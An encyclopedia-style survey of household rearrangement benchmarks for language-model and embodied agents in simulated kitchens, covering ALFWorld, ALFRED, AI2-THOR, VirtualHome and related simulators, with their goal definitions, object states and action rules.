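# Household rearrangement benchmarks for language-model agents in simulated kitchens

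## The rearrangement task and the household agent

Household rearrangement benchmarks test whether a computer program can bring the objects in a simulated home, usually a kitchen, into a required state, such as a clean bowl in a cabinet or a shuffled room restored to its original arrangement. Researchers call such a program an embodied agent because it perceives and acts from a position inside a physical or simulated space. Deitke, Batra and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop*, contrast this with passive tasks such as classifying images, where the program's answer has no effect on the next image it receives. When an embodied agent opens a fridge, it changes the kitchen it then has to work in. In many of these tests the agent is now a language model, which reads a description of what is in front of it and writes its next action.

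One of the shorter tasks in common use is "clean some bowl and put it in cabinet". It comes from *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a text-based household, and *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) follows one run of it. The agent starts with the task sentence and a list of the room's receptacles, the field's word for anything that can hold other objects, such as numbered cabinets, countertops and a sink basin. The list doesn't mention a bowl. The agent finds none in cabinet 6 or cabinet 5, then reads at cabinet 4 that there is a "bowl 1". It takes the bowl, cleans it at the sink basin and places it in a cabinet. The run takes ten steps, and the task counts as done because the simulator's record shows a clean bowl in a cabinet. The agent in this run is a simple script that visits cabinets in a fixed order, but a language model reads the same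 text and issues the same commands.

An episode is one attempt at such a task. It lasts until the agent succeeds, reaches the step limit (fifty steps in ALFWorld) or decides to stop. Each command is an action, and the environment responds with an observation, which is a line of text here and a camera image in other benchmarks.

The text observations are terse. *Competence-Aware AI Agents with Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (2024) prints the log of another bowl-cleaning run, in which a language-model agent finds the bowl at its first stop. When the agent takes the bowl, the environment returns "You pick up the bowl 1 from the cabinet 1", and when it washes the bowl, "You clean the bowl 1 using the sinkbasin 1". A second agent failed the same task. It kept searching for a bowl after it had picked one up, and it tried to take "bowl 3" from a cabinet that held a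 vase, which returned "Nothing happens." ALFWorld returns those two words for every failed action, without a reason, so the agent has to work out whether the object was absent, the name was wrong or a precondition (a fact that must hold before an action can succeed) was missing. For example, in the household tasks that *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) uses, an agent can pick up only what is within its reach.

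The agent never sees the whole kitchen. *State-OPD* (2026) reproduces an episode in which the goal is a clean mug in the coffee machine. The opening text lists twenty-five receptacles but not their contents. The agent checks the cabinets in numerical order, opening the three that are closed, and takes a mug from cabinet 6 as its tenth action. The simulator's record included the mug from the start, but it did not appear in the agent's observations until the ninth action. This limit on what the agent can observe is called partial observability, and it is why a household agent has to search and remember as well as plan.

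At each step, the simulator produces an observation, and the harness, which is the program around the model, passes it to the model together with the goal. The model writes an action, and the simulator carries it out and produces the next observation. Chen and Chen write the agent's input at step t as x_t = (g, h_t, o_t, M_t), where g is the goal, h_t is a window of past observations and actions, o_t is the current observation, and M_t is the list of admissible actions, meaning everything the agent could do at that moment. The agent draws its next action from its policy, a probability distribution π(· | x_t). For the trained agents in their study, the window covers two steps, so by the time such an agent stands at the sink with its bowl, the text about cabinets 6 and 5 has dropped out of the input. Other set-ups give the agent less information about its admissible actions. In *Neurosymbolic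 Embodied Agents* (2026), the agents receive camera images and the goal, but never the list.

### A formal definition

Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020) set out the general form of the task in *Rearrangement*. They observed that several simulators already let an agent move objects, but the field had no shared task that would make results comparable, as image classification had done for computer vision. They proposed rearrangement as that task. An agent receives a goal specification g = φ(s₀, S*) and must turn the starting state s₀ into a state in S*, using only its observations.

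A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment. The episode begins in state s₀, and S* is the set of all acceptable end states. Household goals rarely specify a single arrangement. With two bowls and six cabinets, for example, there are twelve ways to have one clean bowl in one cabinet, even ignoring its position on the shelf and the state of the rest of the kitchen. A convenient way to define S* is with a finite list of predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the state, such as "the bowl is in the cabinet". S* then consists of every state in which all of these predicates, called goal conditions, are true. A benchmark's success rate is the share of episodes that end with all goal conditions met.

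The function φ represents how the designer tells the agent what result is wanted. It takes the starting state and the set S* and produces g, which may be a sentence, a photograph or something else. It needs the starting state because some goals are relative to it. For example, "move the kettle a little to the left" does not specify a position unless the kettle's original position is known. The designer knows S*, but the agent is given only g and has to use it to reach some member of S*. If g omits information about S*, the agent has to resolve the ambiguity by guessing, looking around or relying on knowledge of how kitchens usually work.

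Batra and colleagues formalize this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting under incomplete information. The probability of the next state depends only on the current state and the action, T(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = Pr(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), but the agent sees observations and never the state itself. Its policy may therefore use all its earlier observations and actions along with g. The agents above use a two-step window, which is much narrower than the definition permits.

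The state in the 2020 formulation is purely geometric. Each rigid part has a position and a rotation, each described by three numbers, and the state space is the product of the possible positions and rotations of all n parts. A fridge counts as two parts, a body and a door, joined by a hinge. Fifty parts would give three hundred numbers, though hinges and other joints rule out many of the combinations. The state omits mass, friction and speed because it is used only to specify where things start and where they should end. The definition also does not constrain the states in between, so an agent that carries a bowl around the kitchen twice before putting it in the sink meets the goal as well as one that goes straight there.

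### Five ways to state the goal

Batra and colleagues list five ways to specify a goal, of which the geometric one is the most literal. It might require a mug's centre of mass to end up forty centimetres to the left of where it is now, the mug to fill a certain box in space, or the mug to have an exact position and rotation. If the goal specifies only the centre of mass, a mug lying on its side can pass. Geometric goals are also hard for people to give, because few know the coordinates of the objects in their kitchens. These goals tend to cover a few objects and leave the rest of the kitchen unspecified.

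A photograph of the tidy counter is easier to obtain, but it specifies only what is in view. If the sugar bowl is outside the frame, it could belong anywhere out there, and a photograph of a closed cabinet doesn't show that the mug belongs inside. A video, or several pictures from well-chosen angles, leaves fewer possibilities.

Instructions in everyday language are less precise still. "Put the mug next to the kettle" doesn't specify which side, how near or, in some kitchens, which mug. People also differ in how precisely they describe the same task. For *ALFRED* (2019), a collection of household tasks with instructions, several people each described the goal of a task. For one task, one person wrote "Put a bowl with a spoon in it on the table", and another wrote "Move a spoon and bowl to a table". Read literally, the second instruction allows an agent to leave the spoon beside the bowl,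 which the first rules out.

Predicates remove that kind of doubt. A designer writes in(bowl1, cabinet4) or on(plate1, table1), and a program checks each statement against the state. But the definitions of the predicates can still be vague. Batra and colleagues point out that "on" means one thing for a cup on a table and another for a clock on a wall, and that no simple geometric rule covers both. A list of predicates also leaves everything it omits unchecked, so a bowl can be in its cabinet while every plate in the kitchen is on the floor. Batra and colleagues therefore want a separate test that the agent has done no harm elsewhere. Predicates are a poor way for people to give orders, but designers can use them as a common format for the other kinds of goal. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* does this with a fixed parser, which turns each benchmark's goal annotation into object classes and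 relations between them, without naming individual objects.

The last option replaces the description with experience. The agent spends some time in the kitchen in its goal state, someone disturbs the room, and the instruction amounts to "make it like it was before". In principle, this experience can give the agent more information than any sentence or photograph could, but it doesn't show which details matter. If a mug stood on the second shelf with its handle pointing left, the agent cannot tell from one visit whether the handle's direction mattered. Batra and colleagues suggest also showing the agent some rooms that are not in the goal state, so that it can learn which differences matter.

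This fifth specification, a visit to the tidy room, tests memory in a way the others do not. The agent can consult a sentence or a photograph throughout the episode, but after a visit it has only what it stored, and it had to choose what to store before knowing which objects would move. An agent that stored only "some mugs on a shelf" cannot later recover which shelf was the right one, however well it plans. RoomR, a benchmark for restoring shuffled rooms, specifies its goal this way.

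Language goals suit language models because they are already in the form the model takes as input. The larger benefit is that the model does not need to have been trained on the exact wording. Shridhar and colleagues trained an agent, which predates the use of large language models for these tasks, on goals from templates. The two cleaning templates were "put a clean {obj} in {recep}" and "clean some {obj} and put it in {recep}". They then tested the agent on goals that people had written, which included 66 verbs and 189 nouns absent from the templates, among them "rinse", "chill" and "cupboard". In unfamiliar rooms of the visual simulator, its success rate fell from 10% to 3%. A model trained on a large amount of ordinary English has had examples of "rinse the bowl" and "clean the bowl" used for much the same job. *Think Twice, Act Once* has since tested rewording directly, with tasks that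 phrase the same goal in different ways.

Such models can also supply what a request omits. "Set the table for four", for example, does not specify the plates, the forks or their positions. *Set It Up* (2025) uses a language model's common sense to fill in such details, and its written task specifications can list the usual patterns for a single diner in Western, Chinese or Japanese style. But the model may fill in what is typical when the kitchen requires something else. The instruction "clean the dishware that needs cleaning", from *SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026), has no typical answer, because the agent has to inspect the kitchen to find out which dishes are dirty.

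How much worse a sentence works than a picture depends on what other information the agent has. *ForeSay* (2026) compared the two in a simulated robot placement test and found safe placement in 84.1% of cases with sentences and 86.4% with goal images. The uncertainty on that difference runs from 8.7 points in favour of images to 4.2 points in favour of sentences, so the test does not establish a difference between them. But in both conditions the robot also received the exact point at which to release the object, so the sentence never had to convey where the object should end up, which is the part of a placement that language handles worst.

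Current work does not fit neatly into these five categories. *Audio-Visual Rearrangement* (2026) divides the field into restoring a room the agent has seen, following instructions, and inferring where things belong from common sense or the owner's preferences. In the third case, the agent receives almost no g, although the set S* still exists in the mind of whoever lives there.

### What the 2020 proposal left out

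Batra and colleagues restricted their proposal to rigid objects and objects made of rigid parts, such as cabinets with doors. They excluded cutting, drilling, liquids, cloth and rope, which ruled out chopping onions, pouring coffee, boiling water and folding towels. They set these limits because they wanted problems that were hard but feasible. They added that changes to an object's condition, such as heating a skillet or washing a dish, require causal knowledge and separate ways of checking the result.

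The agent in the bowl episode washes a dish. A clean bowl and a dirty one can have the same position and rotation, so a purely geometric state cannot distinguish them. The task fits the definition only if the state also records whether each object is clean, which is easy to add using the predicate form of S*. ALFRED already had slicing tasks in 2019, and in ALFWorld, which appeared within weeks of the 2020 proposal, agents clean, heat and cool objects. Wei and colleagues include cleaning and slicing among their benchmark's skills and build heating and cooling from other skills.

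These kitchens mostly avoid the difficulty that worried the 2020 group. In ALFWorld, a successful cleaning action changes the bowl's record from "not clean" to "clean" without simulating running water. Wei and colleagues' executor likewise updates an object's state and appearance directly. This is enough to test whether an agent knows that a bowl must go to the sink before it goes to the cabinet, but a success rate on such a task does not show whether the agent could get dried egg off the bowl.

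### From Shakey to language models

The underlying idea is much older than simulated kitchens. In the late 1960s the Shakey robot project at the research institute SRI led to STRIPS, a notation in which a plan is a sequence of operators, each with its preconditions, a list of facts it makes true and a list of facts it deletes. Taking a bowl deletes "the bowl is in cabinet 4" and adds "the agent holds the bowl". A successor, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), became the standard at the 1998 planning competition, as Agia (2021) recounts in *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-driven 3D Perception and Planning*. Roboticists meanwhile worked on rearrangement planning, the search for a series of pushes and grasps that leads from one configuration of objects to another, and typically assumed that each object's shape and position were already known. Household simulators dropped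 that assumption and gave the agent a camera view instead. VirtualHome (2018) represented chores as programs that run in furnished virtual apartments, and ALFRED (2019) set its written instructions in the simulated rooms of AI2-THOR. In exchange, they simplified grasping. In ALFRED, as Deitke and colleagues explain, a pick-up command succeeds if the agent is close enough to the object and looking at it. ALFWorld then turned ALFRED's rooms into text and returned to the older notation, using PDDL to describe each scene and a classical planning system to track the state. The text format also made the kitchen accessible to language models. *ReAct* (2022) had a model alternate written reasoning with actions in ALFWorld, researchers later trained open models on the same games, and by late 2026 Chen and Chen described ALFWorld as the main benchmark for such training.

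## How a simulated kitchen represents objects and actions

The Allen Institute for AI released AI2-THOR, the simulator behind ALFRED and ALFWorld, in 2017. Comparable indoor simulators of the time were mainly suitable for navigation, because an agent could move through their rooms but not change anything in them. *AI2-THOR* (Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2017) added "actionable" objects, such as microwaves that open, bread that an agent can slice and faucets that run. The original collection has 120 rooms, divided equally among kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. Professional 3D artists modelled them by hand from reference photographs.

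The system consists of a researcher's Python code and Unity, a game engine that stores the room, calculates the physics and draws the pictures. The code sends an action to Unity, which carries it out and returns an event containing the camera image and a metadata record of the room's interactive objects. A sticky note on the fridge appears in the image but has no record, because it is only there as clutter. By default, the event describes the room after the action has finished, so the agent never sees a door halfway through opening. Unity then waits for the next action, and nothing in the kitchen changes even if a language model takes two minutes to choose it. This suits slow models, but it means the standard set-up cannot test whether an agent reaches a pan before it boils over.

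### The record of each object

A mug's record gives its position, rotation, mass, materials and distance from the camera, along with the receptacles that contain it. A receptacle's record lists its contents. *PIGLeT* (2021), a project that used the simulator to teach a language model how actions affect objects, reports 42 attributes per object. Many come in pairs. For example, one attribute records whether an object can get dirty, and another records whether it is dirty now.

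The Allen Institute for AI's *object state changes* documentation lists direct commands for most of these conditions. Version 2.0, from June 2019, added changes that happen automatically when one object affects another.

| Condition | Recorded values | Examples of automatic change | Reversible without a reset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | any degree from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open) | – | yes |
| Dirty | yes or no | running water cleans a dirty bowl | yes |
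| Filled | empty, water, coffee or wine | a running faucet or coffee machine fills a mug; tipping the mug past 90 degrees empties it | yes |
| Cooked | yes or no | a microwave cooks the potato inside it when it comes on | no |
| Sliced | yes or no | – | no |
| Broken | yes or no | a hard enough collision breaks a vase | no |
| Switched on | yes or no | water puts out a lit candle | yes |
| Temperature | cold, room temperature or hot | a fridge cools its contents and a lit burner heats a pan; both effects fade over time | yes |

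The automatic changes can combine. For example, a dirty, empty mug placed under a running faucet comes out clean and full of water. If the agent then tips the mug over, the water disappears without leaving a puddle, so no benchmark can use this record to penalize a wet floor. An egg also cannot be overcooked, because "cooked" has only two values.

Some actions cannot be undone without resetting the scene. Slicing an apple, for example, deletes it and puts several slices in its place. If the goal requires a whole apple and the kitchen has only one, a single slice command makes the task impossible.

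Developers usually withhold the metadata from the agent because, as a later version of *AI2-THOR* (2017) explains, a simple hand-written rule could solve most tasks with it. They use it instead to calculate rewards, build expert demonstrations and construct test sets. An agent that works from images therefore has to infer what the scoring program reads directly, and the images do not always show it. Tupini, Liden and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem while building *AsgardBench*, a planning test for vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Sliced bread in AI2-THOR looks almost the same as whole bread, and a toaster that is on can look almost the same as one that is off. They moved the bread slices slightly apart to make them easier to recognize, and removed the pepper shaker because it was nearly indistinguishable from the salt shaker.

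### Camera, movement and reach

The agent's body is an upright capsule, 1.8 metres tall and 0.2 metres in radius, that cannot pass through objects. In the Allen Institute for AI's example settings, it moves in steps of 0.25 metres on a grid and turns 90 degrees at a time. Its camera has a 90-degree field of view and produces images of 300 by 300 pixels. According to the institute's *Agent Navigation* guide for version 2.1.0, the agent can also crouch and can tilt its camera in 30-degree steps, from 30 degrees above horizontal to 60 degrees below. Four directions, four tilts and two heights give 32 views from each point on the grid. Crouching lowers the camera but not the capsule, so the agent can look under a table but cannot crawl beneath it.

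Whether the agent can act on an object depends on a technical definition of "visible". The object must be in the camera's frame and within a set distance of the agent, 1.5 metres by default. A ray from the camera must also reach it without hitting something else first. A mug on the far side of the kitchen can appear clearly in the image but not count as visible. An object behind glass can count as visible even though the agent cannot reach it. The Allen Institute for AI gives the example of a sponge behind a shower door.

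An agent can therefore identify the right object, choose the right action and still fail because it is standing a step too far away. Standing too close can also make the action fail, because a fridge door that hits something as it swings returns to its previous position. Tupini and colleagues wanted to test planning separately from positioning errors, so their program places the agent where the interaction will work.

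### From command to result

To pick up a mug, the agent issues the command PickupObject with the mug's identifier, a string made from its type and coordinates. If the harness supplies the identifier, the agent can use it directly. Otherwise, the agent can give two numbers between 0 and 1 for how far across and how far down the image the mug appears, and the simulator returns the identifier of whatever object is at that point.

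The simulator then checks the preconditions. The mug must be a type of object the agent can pick up, and it must be visible and within reach. The space in front of the camera, where the mug will go, must be clear, and the mug must not overlap a wall or cupboard once there. If every check passes, the mug jumps to that space and its record changes to "picked up". If any check fails, the room stays as it was. According to the Allen Institute for AI's *environment state* page, the returned event then marks the action as unsuccessful and includes an error message giving the cause.

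The benchmark's designer decides how much of that message the agent receives. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" without giving a cause. Tupini and colleagues pass on only the word "Success" or "Failure" in their standard condition, but one variant includes explanations such as "Mug must be in the SinkBasin to clean", which tell the agent how to correct its mistake.

The planner in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* represents such a step with two equations, using the add and delete lists that STRIPS introduced. Let s be the set of facts that currently hold. The available actions are

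A(s) = {a | pre(a) ⊆ s},

which means every action whose preconditions are all in s. Carrying out one of them gives the next state,

T(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

which is s without the deleted facts and with the added ones. For the mug, the preconditions include "the hand is empty", a fact that the action then deletes.

### Washing a mug in an occupied sink

Tupini and colleagues print the log of a longer run that shows how these conditions interact. The agent has to make coffee in a mug, drink it, and then wash the mug and put it away. The mug also needs washing before the agent makes the coffee, and an egg and a salt shaker are evidently in the sink. The table starts with the mug in the agent's hand and omits two FIND commands, which only reposition the agent. The rules are part of *AsgardBench*'s own layer on top of AI2-THOR, and the agent receives them in its instructions.

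| Action | Precondition | State change |
|---|---|---|
| PUT CounterTop | the agent holds something; the counter has room | the mug moves from hand to counter |
| PICKUP Egg | the hand is empty; the egg is in view | the egg moves from sink to hand |
| PUT CounterTop | as above | the egg moves from hand to counter |
| PUT SinkBasin | the agent holds something: **not met** | none; the log records a failure |
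| PICKUP Mug | the hand is empty; the mug is in view | the mug moves from counter to hand |
| PUT SinkBasin | the agent holds something; the basin has room | the mug moves from hand to sink |
| PICKUP SaltShaker | the hand is empty; the shaker is in view | the shaker moves from sink to hand |
| PUT CounterTop | as above | the shaker moves from hand to counter |
| PICKUP DishSponge | the hand is empty; the sponge is in view | the sponge moves to the hand |
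| TOGGLE_ON Faucet | the sink holds nothing except dishes or cookware | the faucet changes from off to on |
| CLEAN Mug | the mug is in the sink; the faucet is on; the agent holds the sponge | the mug changes from dirty to clean |
| TOGGLE_OFF Faucet | the faucet is on | the faucet changes from on to off |

Only one of the twelve actions cleans the mug. Most of the others follow from two rules: the agent can hold only one item at a time, and food or utensils in the sink block the faucet. If the basin had room, the agent could have saved three actions by putting the mug straight into the sink and then removing the egg and the shaker.

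The number of steps in a task depends on the rules the benchmark's designers chose. In plain AI2-THOR, a dirty mug becomes clean as soon as it is under running water, even without a sponge. A researcher's program can also clean the mug without using the sink by sending the command CleanObject. ALFWorld requires only one "clean" command at the sink basin. A success rate for "cleaning tasks" on one benchmark therefore does not apply to another, even when both use the same thirty kitchens.

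### What the pointing abstraction leaves out

The pick-up command specifies an object's identifier but no grip, force or angle of approach, so the commands for picking up a mug and a knife differ only in the identifier. AI2-THOR's developers intended this for research on high-level planning, where errors in controlling an arm would obscure the planning errors under study. They also provide agents with simulated arms for researchers who want to include arm-control errors.

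The held object floats at the bottom of the image without a hand, and a large object blocks part of the view. Tupini and colleagues drew a translucent hand over the image because even a person could sometimes mistake a held salt shaker for one on the table.

The agent can get around the one-item limit by using a container. Plates, bowls and pots are receptacles that it can also pick up, and their contents move with them. To move an egg and an apple, for example, the agent can put both on a plate and carry the plate. The simulator can therefore be used to test whether an agent will use a container this way, though the usual tasks rarely require it.

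Receptacles accept only certain types of object. In the Allen Institute for AI's *receptacle object types* list for version 2.1.0, a coffee machine accepts only a mug, and a stove burner accepts only a kettle, a pan or a pot. These rules prevent absurd placements, but some are arbitrary. For example, a mug accepts a knife but a cup does not, and a cabinet accepts a book but not a fork. An agent that tries to put a fork in a cabinet, which is possible in any real kitchen, cannot tell from the image that the action will fail. Objects must also fit physically, so a bowl may go into some cabinets and not others.

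Physics plays a limited role in these tasks, even though the simulator supports it. AI2-THOR models mass and friction, and an agent that pushes over a table can break the dishes on it. The Allen Institute for AI's *interactive physics* page describes two ways to put an object down. With physics on, an apple placed on an uneven surface may roll off, and the result can differ between attempts. With physics off, the apple stays where the simulator places it. Benchmark designers have a reason to choose the second option because they need repeatable results, but then they can't test whether an agent places objects carefully.

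Tupini and colleagues found that scores varied between runs even when they set the models to produce their most probable output, and they attributed the variation to both the simulator and the models. They also excluded several faulty kitchens, including ones where objects appear below the floor or an invisible surface prevents objects from being placed.

### VirtualHome: the home as a graph

Each line of a VirtualHome program names an action and its objects, for example "[grab] ⟨mug⟩ (1)", where the number identifies a particular mug. In *VirtualHome* (2018), these programs controlled animated characters in Unity, partly to produce videos of household activities. The character had full information about the scene, so it didn't need to search for anything. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* later used the same homes but limited the agent's camera view, which made search necessary.

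The state of a VirtualHome apartment is a graph. Its nodes are the rooms, objects and characters, and its edges are relations such as "inside" and "on". *GG-LLM* (2023) used a three-room apartment with 443 items in 115 classes to forecast human activity. An action changes an object's attributes or the edges between nodes. Moving a mug from the table to the sink, for instance, removes one edge and adds another. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses twenty of these homes with six types of action: walk, grab, open, put, put in and switch. The rules are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result.

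VirtualHome has two versions. According to *TESS* (2026), one runs in Unity with images and physical modelling, while the other runs entirely in Python and only updates the graph. The two equations above completely describe what happens in the Python version. A planning study may need little else. For its experiments, *Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics* (2025) replaced most of the simulator with a planning model based on VirtualHome's documented preconditions and effects, in which each state corresponds to exactly one graph.

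This lets researchers test with little computation whether a model can put a long series of actions in the right order, because they can check an entire plan without rendering any images. But a graph with the edge "the mug is in the cabinet" does not represent whether the mug fits, whether it is upright or whether the plate behind it fell out. The twenty homes also offer less variety than their number suggests, because the graph omits much of the detail that distinguishes one scene from another. Researchers accept these limits for planning work, and *TESS* (October 2026) describes VirtualHome as a popular testbed for it.

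### Habitat 2.0 and OmniGibson: more physics

Habitat 2.0 and OmniGibson instead move towards making the robot use its arm. The first Habitat had 1,000 scenes but no changing object states and no arm. Habitat 2.0 added both but has less variety. AI2-THOR's developers published a comparison that lists 105 scenes and 92 objects for Habitat 2.0, against 3,578 interactive objects for AI2-THOR. They had an interest in the result, but the numbers fit the general pattern that an object a robot must grasp takes more work to model than one it only has to see.

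Habitat 2.0 can test whether a robot can grasp the mug, a step that is assumed to succeed with a pointing command. But it is hard to tell why a robot failed. Tupini and colleagues cite Habitat 2.0's results as evidence that agents do much better when they divide a task into separate skills than when one policy controls everything. A low score for the single policy may therefore reflect poor control of the arm rather than a poor plan.

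OmniGibson is the simulator for BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 everyday household activities. Its treatment of object conditions comes from iGibson 2.0, an earlier Stanford simulator that uses stored quantities to determine whether a condition is true or false. In Stanford's *Extended States and Logic States* documentation, whether food is cooked depends on its current temperature and a maximum temperature, and whether a surface is stained depends on a stain level. AI2-THOR records temperature only as "hot", "cold" or "room temperature", and dirtiness only as "dirty" or "clean". With a stain level, a cleaning action could in principle leave a plate half clean, and a benchmark could require the agent to continue.

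Stanford's BEHAVIOR database labels a sink as a source of water and particles, and as a place where particles can drain away. The predicates for the sink include "covered", "inside" and "next to". One of the tasks is to boil water, which the 2020 rearrangement proposal left out.

OmniGibson runs on Isaac Sim, a robotics simulator from the chip company Nvidia. According to a review, *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2026), this lets benchmarks assess whether an action is physically feasible and how robust it is, as well as whether the task succeeds. The drawback, according to Tupini and colleagues, is that problems with physics and low-level control strongly affect BEHAVIOR-1K scores and can hide weaknesses in planning. Kitchen-R, a 2025 benchmark set in a digital copy of a real kitchen, addresses this by separating task planning from low-level control.

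### ProcTHOR: more houses, the same rules

ProcTHOR, from 2022, adds more rooms but keeps AI2-THOR's objects and actions. It generates a floor plan, divides it into rooms and places objects where they plausibly belong. Its first release had 10,000 houses. AI2-THOR's 120 hand-built rooms had turned out to be few enough for agents to memorize. Kolve and colleagues had presented hand-built rooms as an advantage in 2017, because automatically generated scenes can have their own biases.

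*ProcTHOR* (2022) tested how much this helped by training navigation agents on different numbers of generated houses. Each agent trained until it succeeded in 80% of its training episodes, and was then tested in other environments. In AI2-THOR's hand-built rooms, success rose from 28.7% with ten training houses to 64.9% with 10,000. The agent trained on ten houses had evidently learned those houses more than it had learned to search. In RoboTHOR, a set of hand-built apartments, success rose from 8.5% to 44.5%.

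The improvement varied by test setting. On HM3D, a collection of scanned real homes, agents succeeded in 10.4% of episodes after training in 100 generated houses and in 9.7% after training in 10,000. Adding more houses from the same generator may help little when the test rooms are very different from the generated ones. The developers commissioned ArchitecTHOR, ten large houses built by hand, to check whether agents were learning patterns specific to the generator. Success there rose from 11.3% to 27.0%, a much smaller gain than in the single rooms.

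Generated houses are good for testing whether an agent can cope with a new layout, but they cannot test whether it can cope with a new kind of object or a new rule, because every house uses the same kinds of objects and the same rules. For example, a mug becomes clean in the same way in every house.

### The platforms in 2025 and 2026

The latest announcement on the Allen Institute for AI's *ai2thor* code page dates from May 2021, but researchers continue to build on the simulator. *AsgardBench* (2026) uses it, and *DualTHOR* (2025) extends it to humanoid robots with two arms. *Vision Language Action Models in Robotic Manipulation*, a 2025 review, still lists it beside Habitat and Isaac Sim as a platform for producing robot training data. According to the review, AI2-THOR provides images, depth and object states, while Isaac Sim also provides laser scanning and measurements of force and torque,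 which a robot needs to feel whether it is holding a mug.

Newer platforms have mostly followed the second path. AgentWorld (2025) uses Isaac Sim to generate homes and lets people remotely operate a mobile robot in them, so that their movements become training data. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) presents another large open platform for robot navigation and manipulation. Researchers still use the older simulators for language models that only have to choose the next action. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (August 2026), for example, ran its experiments in VirtualHome and in ALFWorld, whose rooms come from AI2-THOR's original 120.

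## How the kitchen is turned into a text game

AI2-THOR supplies rooms, objects and actions, but no tasks for an agent to complete. ALFRED added household tasks in December 2019, with 8,055 demonstrations and 25,743 written descriptions of them. Ten months later, ALFWorld turned most of ALFRED's task types into text games.

### ALFRED: a program plans, people describe

Each ALFRED task combines a task type, an object, a destination and a room, for example "heat", "potato", "countertop" and kitchen 8. The program that chose the combinations was more likely to pick values it had used less often, so that an agent could not score well by ignoring its instructions and always doing the most common task. For each of 2,685 combinations, the developers generated three demonstrations, with the agent and the objects in different random positions. Common sense limited some of the positions, so a fork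 could start in a drawer but an apple could not.

The developers described the room, the effects of each action and the goal in PDDL, a notation for planning problems, and ran a planner to find a sequence of actions that reached the goal. They discarded the attempt if the planner found no solution, or if the simulated agent walked into a wall or opened a door onto itself. Because the planner had the complete state of the room, its demonstrations go straight to the target object, such as a potato, without searching for it. An agent that learns only by copying these demonstrations gets no examples of opening an empty cabinet and moving on to the next one.

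After the demonstrations were recorded, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, watched a video of each one and wrote directions for a "smart robot". A timeline divided the video into stages, and each worker wrote one instruction per stage, such as "Pick up the spoon", and one sentence giving the overall goal. At least three workers described each demonstration. Other workers then compared the descriptions without seeing the video and picked out any that didn't match, such as one that called the potato an egg. The step-by-step directions follow one route ("Turn left, and walk across the room to the microwave"), so they would mislead an agent that started somewhere else.

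At each step, an ALFRED agent chooses one of thirteen actions. Five move its body or camera, seven act on objects (pick up, put, open, close, switch on, switch off and slice), and one ends the episode. To act on an object, the agent must mark the object's pixels in the camera image rather than name it. The simulator then applies the action to the object whose true outline best matches the marked area. An episode ends early after 1,000 steps or more than ten failed actions.

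The first results were poor. The best neural network the developers trained to imitate the demonstrations completed 4.0% of the test tasks in rooms it had trained in and 0.4% in unseen rooms. Five people using a keyboard and mouse under the same restrictions completed 91 of 100 tasks in unseen rooms, so the instructions were clear enough. To find the network's weaknesses, the developers moved it through the first part of a demonstration and let it attempt the next stage alone. In unseen rooms it scored 89% at heating an object but 21% at picking one up, on a measure that deducts for wasted steps. Microwaves look much the same in every kitchen, while the objects to be picked up vary widely.

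### TextWorld: rules in place of physics

In ALFRED, a network that cannot outline a mug fails before it can show whether it can plan. Shridhar and colleagues separated planning from perception using TextWorld, an engine that Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018) built for research on text adventure games. In Zork, one of the best-known of these games, the player types "open mailbox" and reads that there is a leaflet inside.

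TextWorld stores a room as a set of facts and changes them with rules. The rule for taking food out of a container is

at(P, R) ⊗ at(C, R) ⊗ open(C) ⊗ in(F, C) ⊸ at(P, R) ⊗ at(C, R) ⊗ open(C) ⊗ in(F, I).

Here P is the player, R the room, C the container, F the food and I the player's inventory. The symbol ⊗ joins facts that must all be true, and ⊸ replaces the facts on its left with those on its right. When the player takes an apple from an open fridge, the first three facts remain true, and "the apple is in the inventory" replaces "the apple is in the fridge". This notation comes from linear logic, in which using a fact consumes it, so the rule has the same effect as the add and delete lists in STRIPS.

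The engine lists the admissible actions by substituting the room's objects into every rule and keeping the combinations for which the rule's left side is currently true. In Côté and colleagues' example, the fridge is open, an apple is inside it and the player is holding nothing, so the only admissible actions are to close the fridge and to take the apple.

Supplying the list of commands also changes the kind of game. Côté and colleagues distinguish parser-based games, in which the player types commands freely, from choice-based games, in which the player picks each command from a menu. TextWorld can make any game it generates choice-based by supplying the list, and so can ALFWorld.

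### Rebuilding a room from facts

TextWorld normally generates its own rooms and quests. Shridhar and colleagues took theirs from ALFRED, where much of the work was already done. As *Learning to Reason over Scene Graphs* (2023) describes, ALFRED comes with a PDDL file of general rules and a further PDDL file for each task. ALFWorld builds the text game from this material, and a classical planning system called Fast Downward keeps the facts up to date as the agent acts. Shridhar and colleagues give this example of a state:

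at(player, microwave) ⊗ in(mug, microwave) ⊗ closed(microwave) ⊗ openable(microwave).

The command "open microwave" replaces the third fact with open(microwave). None of the four facts gives the mug's size, colour or coordinates.

A text generator fills the facts into sentence templates. When the agent arrives at a countertop, it receives the names of everything on it, but at a closed cabinet it learns only that the cabinet is closed. Because the templates are fixed, the same situation produces the same text. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, use this to penalize wasted actions during training by checking whether the exact text returned has already appeared in the episode. An exact comparison would miss many repeats in camera images or freely worded descriptions.

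The 2020 version has nine main commands: go to, open, close, take, put, toggle, clean, heat and cool. The agent can also use "look", "inventory" and "examine" to get information. "Inventory" lists only what the agent is holding, which is at most one object according to the instructions in *CAST* (2026). "Examine" is of limited use for searching. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026), an agent looking for a spoon wonders whether examining an open drawer might reveal hidden items, but concludes that it would only repeat the contents it read when it opened the drawer.

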